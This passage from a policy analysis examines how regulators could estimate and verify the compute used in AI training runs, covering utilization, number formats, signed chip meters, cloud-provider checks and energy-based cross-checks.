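The United States had a federal reporting rule for training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP from October 2023 until the government rescinded it in January 2025 (Rahman and Tajdari 2026, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*). California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations.

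### Estimating operations from chips and time

EU developers don't need a meter to comply. Guidelines that the European Commission (2025) published in July 2025 let them use any method, as long as they judge the estimate to be accurate within 30% and document their assumptions. The guidelines describe two methods. One starts from the model's design:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Training compute in FLOP, C, is about 6PD, where P is the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) and D is the number of tokens (the pieces of text the model trains on). For each parameter and token, running the model forward takes about two FLOP, and the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about four. A model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens therefore took about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP.

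The other method starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L is the time in seconds, H is the peak FLOP/s of one chip, and U is the utilization, the share of peak that the chips achieved.

This formula resembles a node-hour charge. N × L is the machine time that a scheduler records, and H works like a center's fixed factor for each type of node. U corrects for how the program used that time, and centers leave this correction out of their bills.

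In the guidelines' own examples, U is an assumption. One of them is an image generator trained for 200,000 GPU-hours on A100s, for which the Commission assumes a utilization of 50%:

200,000 × 3,600 s × 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s × 0.50 ≈ 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP

That is just above the 10²³ FLOP threshold. Erben and colleagues report that language model training typically achieves 20% to 60% utilization. At 20%, the image generator would have used 4.3 × 10²² FLOP, less than half the threshold.

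For U, developers need the share of peak, not the "GPU utilization" that most monitoring tools show. Erben and colleagues calculate it from the model's speed in tokens per second:

U = 6 × P × tokens per second ÷ (N × H)

If a developer puts this U into the hardware formula, N and H cancel and the result is 6 × P × D again. The two methods then agree automatically, even if the developer has misstated P or D. This weakens one of the checks that Erben and colleagues propose, which is to compare the two estimates and treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance. A counter could supply a U that doesn't depend on the developer's description of the model.

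### 10,000 chips for 90 days

Suppose a developer trains a model on 10,000 chips for 90 days, and each chip has a peak of 1 PFLOP/s, about the 16-bit peak of an Nvidia H100. At 40% utilization, the total is

10,000 × 7,776,000 s × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 0.40 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The table shows the same calculation for other utilizations and for a run of only 30 days:

| Utilization | 90 days | 30 days |
|---|---|---|
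| 30% | 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 0.78 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 40% | 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 1.04 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 50% | 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 100% (the upper limit) | 7.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

For the 90-day run, an error of 10 percentage points in utilization changes the total by 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is a quarter of the estimate and within the Commission's 30% margin. The error doesn't affect the legal result, because the run passes 10²⁵ FLOP at any utilization above 13%. For the 30-day run, the same error could put the model on the wrong side of that threshold.

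Assuming the wrong number format can cause a larger error. A chip's peak rate is typically twice as high in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit. If the 90-day run used 8-bit arithmetic at 40% of the 8-bit peak, it performed 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twice the first estimate, and the upper limit also doubles, to 1.6 × 10²⁶. The record of chips and time is therefore enough to show that the run stayed below California's threshold if it used 16-bit arithmetic, but not if it used 8-bit. When a GPU handles several formats at once, Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak of the smallest format, which may overstate the total.

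Machine time is still a much better guide to the number of operations in AI training than in science, where the share of peak varies far more. If large training runs stay between 20% and 60% of peak, a regulator who assumed 35% for all of them would be off by less than a factor of two. A measured U would then matter only for runs whose chips could have performed between about 1.7 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP at peak. The 30-day run falls in that range, and the 90-day run is above it.

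### How the two settings differ

| | Supercomputing center | Check on an AI training run |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of the machine | The center | The developer or a cloud company |
| Control of system software | The center's staff | Whoever operates the machine |
| Gain from a low reading | Almost none, because charges depend on time | Fewer legal duties |
| Typical work | Hundreds of different programs, many of them memory-bound | A few very large runs, mostly matrix multiplication |
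| What the total covers | One job | Everything that counts toward one model, possibly on several machines |
| Missing data | Staff can skip the job | The missing part may decide the result |

The biggest difference is who controls the system software. Centers protect the administrator's readings from users. For example, Cankur and colleagues note that Perlmutter's users can't change how often the system reads the GPUs. If a developer runs its own machine, the administrator works for the company whose compute is being metered, so these protections don't help the regulator.

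Rahman and Tajdari distinguish developers who rent GPUs from those who operate them. A renter, much like a user at a supercomputing center, controls its own programs but not the operating system or the hardware, while an operator controls all the software. The centers' experience therefore applies much more directly to rented machines.

Missing data also matters more to a verifier of AI compute than to a supercomputing center. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes a scheme in which a verifier tries to account for all large-scale AI computing, meaning thousands of advanced chips working for several months. Someone who wanted to avoid detection would target the weakest check, so the scheme is only as strong as that check. Supercomputing centers face no such opponent, so Blue Waters could accept a job with data missing from 5% of its nodes because those nodes probably behaved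 like the others.

One possible rule is to count any chip-time without readings as if the chips had run at peak. If 5% of the chip-time in the 90-day example had no readings, the total would rise from 3.1 × 10²⁵ to 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If only 28% had readings, the share of node-hours that Blue Waters' processor counters covered, the total would more than double, to 6.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This would give the operator a strong reason to keep the counters working. No center described in the earlier sections has tried such a rule, so its side effects are unknown.

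### What to count

A counter records arithmetic, but whether that arithmetic counts under the law also depends on its purpose. Under the European Commission's guidelines, developers should generally include all computing that contributes to the model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 private training examples with another model and keeps the best ten, the computing for all 100 counts. Evaluating the finished model doesn't count, nor does training helper models or running exploratory experiments that only teach the staff something. Work that counts and work that doesn't may run on the same chips, so a counter's total may include both.

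Centers partly solve this problem by using the scheduler's record, which assigns each job to a project. An AI developer could similarly label its jobs by model and purpose. But centers can mostly rely on project labels because users have little reason to falsify them, so the centers' experience gives no guidance on checking labels that decide whether a company has legal duties.

Even within one training run, an accurate counter can give a different total from the legal one. To save memory, a program may discard intermediate results (called activations) and calculate them again later. The guidelines leave out this repeated work. If a program repeats the whole forward pass, it performs about eight FLOP per parameter and token instead of six, so the counter shows a third more than the legal total. A regulator could correct for this but would need to know how the program works.

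Operation counts also can't reliably distinguish training from inference, which is running a finished model. Rahman and Tajdari tested 286 non-training configurations on an H100, most of them ordinary inference. In 101 of these, the FLOP per byte fell in the range they found for training. They therefore built a classifier that uses nine other readings, taken once a second, including power, temperature and memory use. It was right about 98% of the time overall, but they tested it on at most eight GPUs at once. The classifier doesn't count operations, so a regulator would still need a separate estimate of total operations.

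The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision, so a regulator doesn't need a separate price for each number format, as a center would for fair billing. But equal counting is a policy choice. For models whose parameters take only one bit each, Erben and colleagues suggest that the 6 in the design formula could fall to 0.16, because the arithmetic uses less energy. The total for the same model and data would then be about 38 times lower.

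It would be sensible to have a meter store raw counts of completed operations, separately for each number format, and to apply the legal rules afterward. If the rules changed, a regulator could recalculate the total without new measurements. The supercomputing centers' experience with ordinary processors supports this approach, since the best hardware events on those processors count completed instructions separately for each format. Their experience is less helpful for the tensor units that perform most of the operations in AI training, because the Perlmutter studies had to assume which format those units were using.

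### Who reads the counter

Researchers have proposed measuring AI computing for several years. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) already lists "high-precision compute measurement" among the hardware mechanisms that could support developers' claims. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, describe how a chip could report its own readings:

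1. A meter on the chip records clock cycles or another indicator of computing activity.
2. A trusted execution environment, a protected part of the chip, ideally collects the readings so that outside software can't alter them.
3. The chip signs the readings with a private key that never leaves its security module.
4. The regulator uses the matching public key to check that the readings came from that chip and that nobody has changed them since.

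O'Gara and colleagues leave open which indicator the meter should use, and the centers' experience shows how much this choice matters. Clock cycles pass whether or not a chip is doing useful arithmetic, so a signed cycle count would be closer to a tamper-resistant record of machine time than to a FLOP count. It would help with the N × L part of the hardware formula but wouldn't supply U.

A signature also doesn't show that the count is right. O'Gara and colleagues note that a security module's output can't be trusted if someone has corrupted its input, so the path from the counter to the protected part of the chip needs protection too. The input can also be wrong without tampering. If Stampede's processors had signed their readings, the signatures would have been valid even when the counts were ten times too high.

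Rahman and Tajdari assume similar safeguards. Their classifier needs readings that the operator can't alter, a signed channel to the regulator and protected monitoring software. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) assumes instead that neither the server nor the GPU can be trusted. It proposes measuring timing and memory behavior, rather than using the manufacturer's counters, to indicate whether a GPU is busy. These measurements are statistical signs of activity and would be hard to convert into a total for compute used.

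On rented machines, the cloud provider could take the readings. It is the closest equivalent to a supercomputing center because it owns the hardware, runs the system software and records machine time for billing. Erben and colleagues describe two ways for a provider to estimate a customer's computing. It can multiply the chips' combined peak speed by the time used and an assumed utilization, or it can use measurements such as the data traffic between chips. They think either method gives only an upper limit on the size of a training run, because the customer may have used some of the computing for other work.

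Checks by cloud providers also have limits that centers never faced. The provider and the developer may belong to the same company. About three-quarters of data centers are outside Europe, so the EU would need other governments to cooperate or would have to enforce its law abroad. Erben and colleagues suggest a voluntary version in which developers ask their providers for the data as proof of compliance. They also discuss having chips log their own activity for inspectors, but write that the technology isn't available yet.

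These proposals seem to have drawn little on supercomputing practice. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* adapts its framework from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Its 18 expert interviews covered computer security, hardware, machine learning, AI policy and international relations. O'Gara and colleagues based their report on a workshop for specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy. Rahman and Tajdari cite two supercomputing studies about recognizing types of work, one from MIT's Supercloud and one from a conference of Cray users, but none of the job-monitoring systems described in earlier sections.

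That is a missed opportunity, because the security proposals deal with who could alter a reading, while computing centers have learned how often readings are wrong even without tampering.

### Testing the meter

A regulator could test the meter the way centers test their counters, by running programs with a known number of operations on every type of chip. Cankur and colleagues used only GPU counters that Perlmutter's staff had already validated, because hardware counters can be noisy.

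This kind of test should work better for AI training than for most scientific work. HPL, which agreed closely with the counters on Blue Waters, consists mostly of matrix multiplication, as AI training does. A fault that appears only in memory-bound programs would affect a training run less than it affected the programs on Stampede. But the test would have to cover every number format the chip supports, which HPL doesn't do.

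A regulator could also train a small model. For 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, the design formula gives 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which would take eight of the chips in the example above about ten hours at 40% utilization. The formula is approximate but can be close. For Llama 3.1 405B, a large language model from Meta, Erben and colleagues compare its result of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP with a detailed calculation of 4.06 × 10²⁵, a difference of about 6%. A larger gap between the formula and the counter in the regulator's test would be a reason to examine the counter.

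A profiler could count operations in more detail during a short test, but it would be far too slow for the full run. Rahman and Tajdari describe a monitoring proposal based on Nvidia's profiler that adds at least 1,200% to the running time, which would stretch a 90-day training run to more than three years. At the overhead of less than 0.1% that TACC reported, the same run would take at most about two hours longer.

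The centers offer no guidance on how to tell whether a meter can still be trusted after the test. They could assume that a counter that passed would keep working the same way, because the people running the machine wanted accurate readings. A regulator would need evidence that the operator hasn't changed the meter or its settings since the test. Signed readings and protected software are meant to provide that evidence, but no center's records show how well they work in practice.

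### Comparing the meter with other records

Supercomputing centers found many errors by comparing one record with another. For an AI compute meter, the most useful comparison is probably with machine time, which Blue Waters recorded far more completely than readings from its processors' hardware counters. Billing records could show which AI chips a developer used and for how long. Multiplying that time by the chips' peak FLOP per second gives an upper limit on any correct FLOP count.

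Electricity is another possible check, because someone can measure it without using the chip's own software. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a sensor coil to record 23.4 hours of the current flowing into a GPU, and fitted a statistical model to reference recordings of permitted work (idling and inference). The statistical model flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained prohibited training. But the method depends on knowing what the GPU was doing during the reference recordings. If the operator was actually training an AI model at the time, the method can miss later training.

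An outside measurement can also check a GPU's own power readings. Rahman and Tajdari connected a desktop computer to a smart plug and compared the plug's readings with the GPU's. In ordinary workloads, power at the plug rose by 0.97 W for each additional watt the GPU reported, so the GPU's readings tracked changes in its power use well. They tested only one computer, so this is weak evidence about data centers.

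Converting energy to FLOP is much harder, because the energy used per operation depends on the program and even on the individual chip. The energy reading may also have an unknown error. According to *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), Nvidia's documentation gives an accuracy of ±5% for power readings on two much older generations of GPU, but no figure for the total-energy counter on the A100's generation. Energy records could show that 10,000 chips were working hard for 90 days when the developer had declared them idle, but not whether a run took 0.9 × 10²⁵ or 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

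Comparing estimates has the same weakness near a threshold. Erben and colleagues report that estimates from the hardware and design methods can differ by up to a factor of two even without dishonesty. If a run took 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the developer reported 0.8 × 10²⁵, the gap would be within that range, and the comparison alone wouldn't give the regulator a reason to object.
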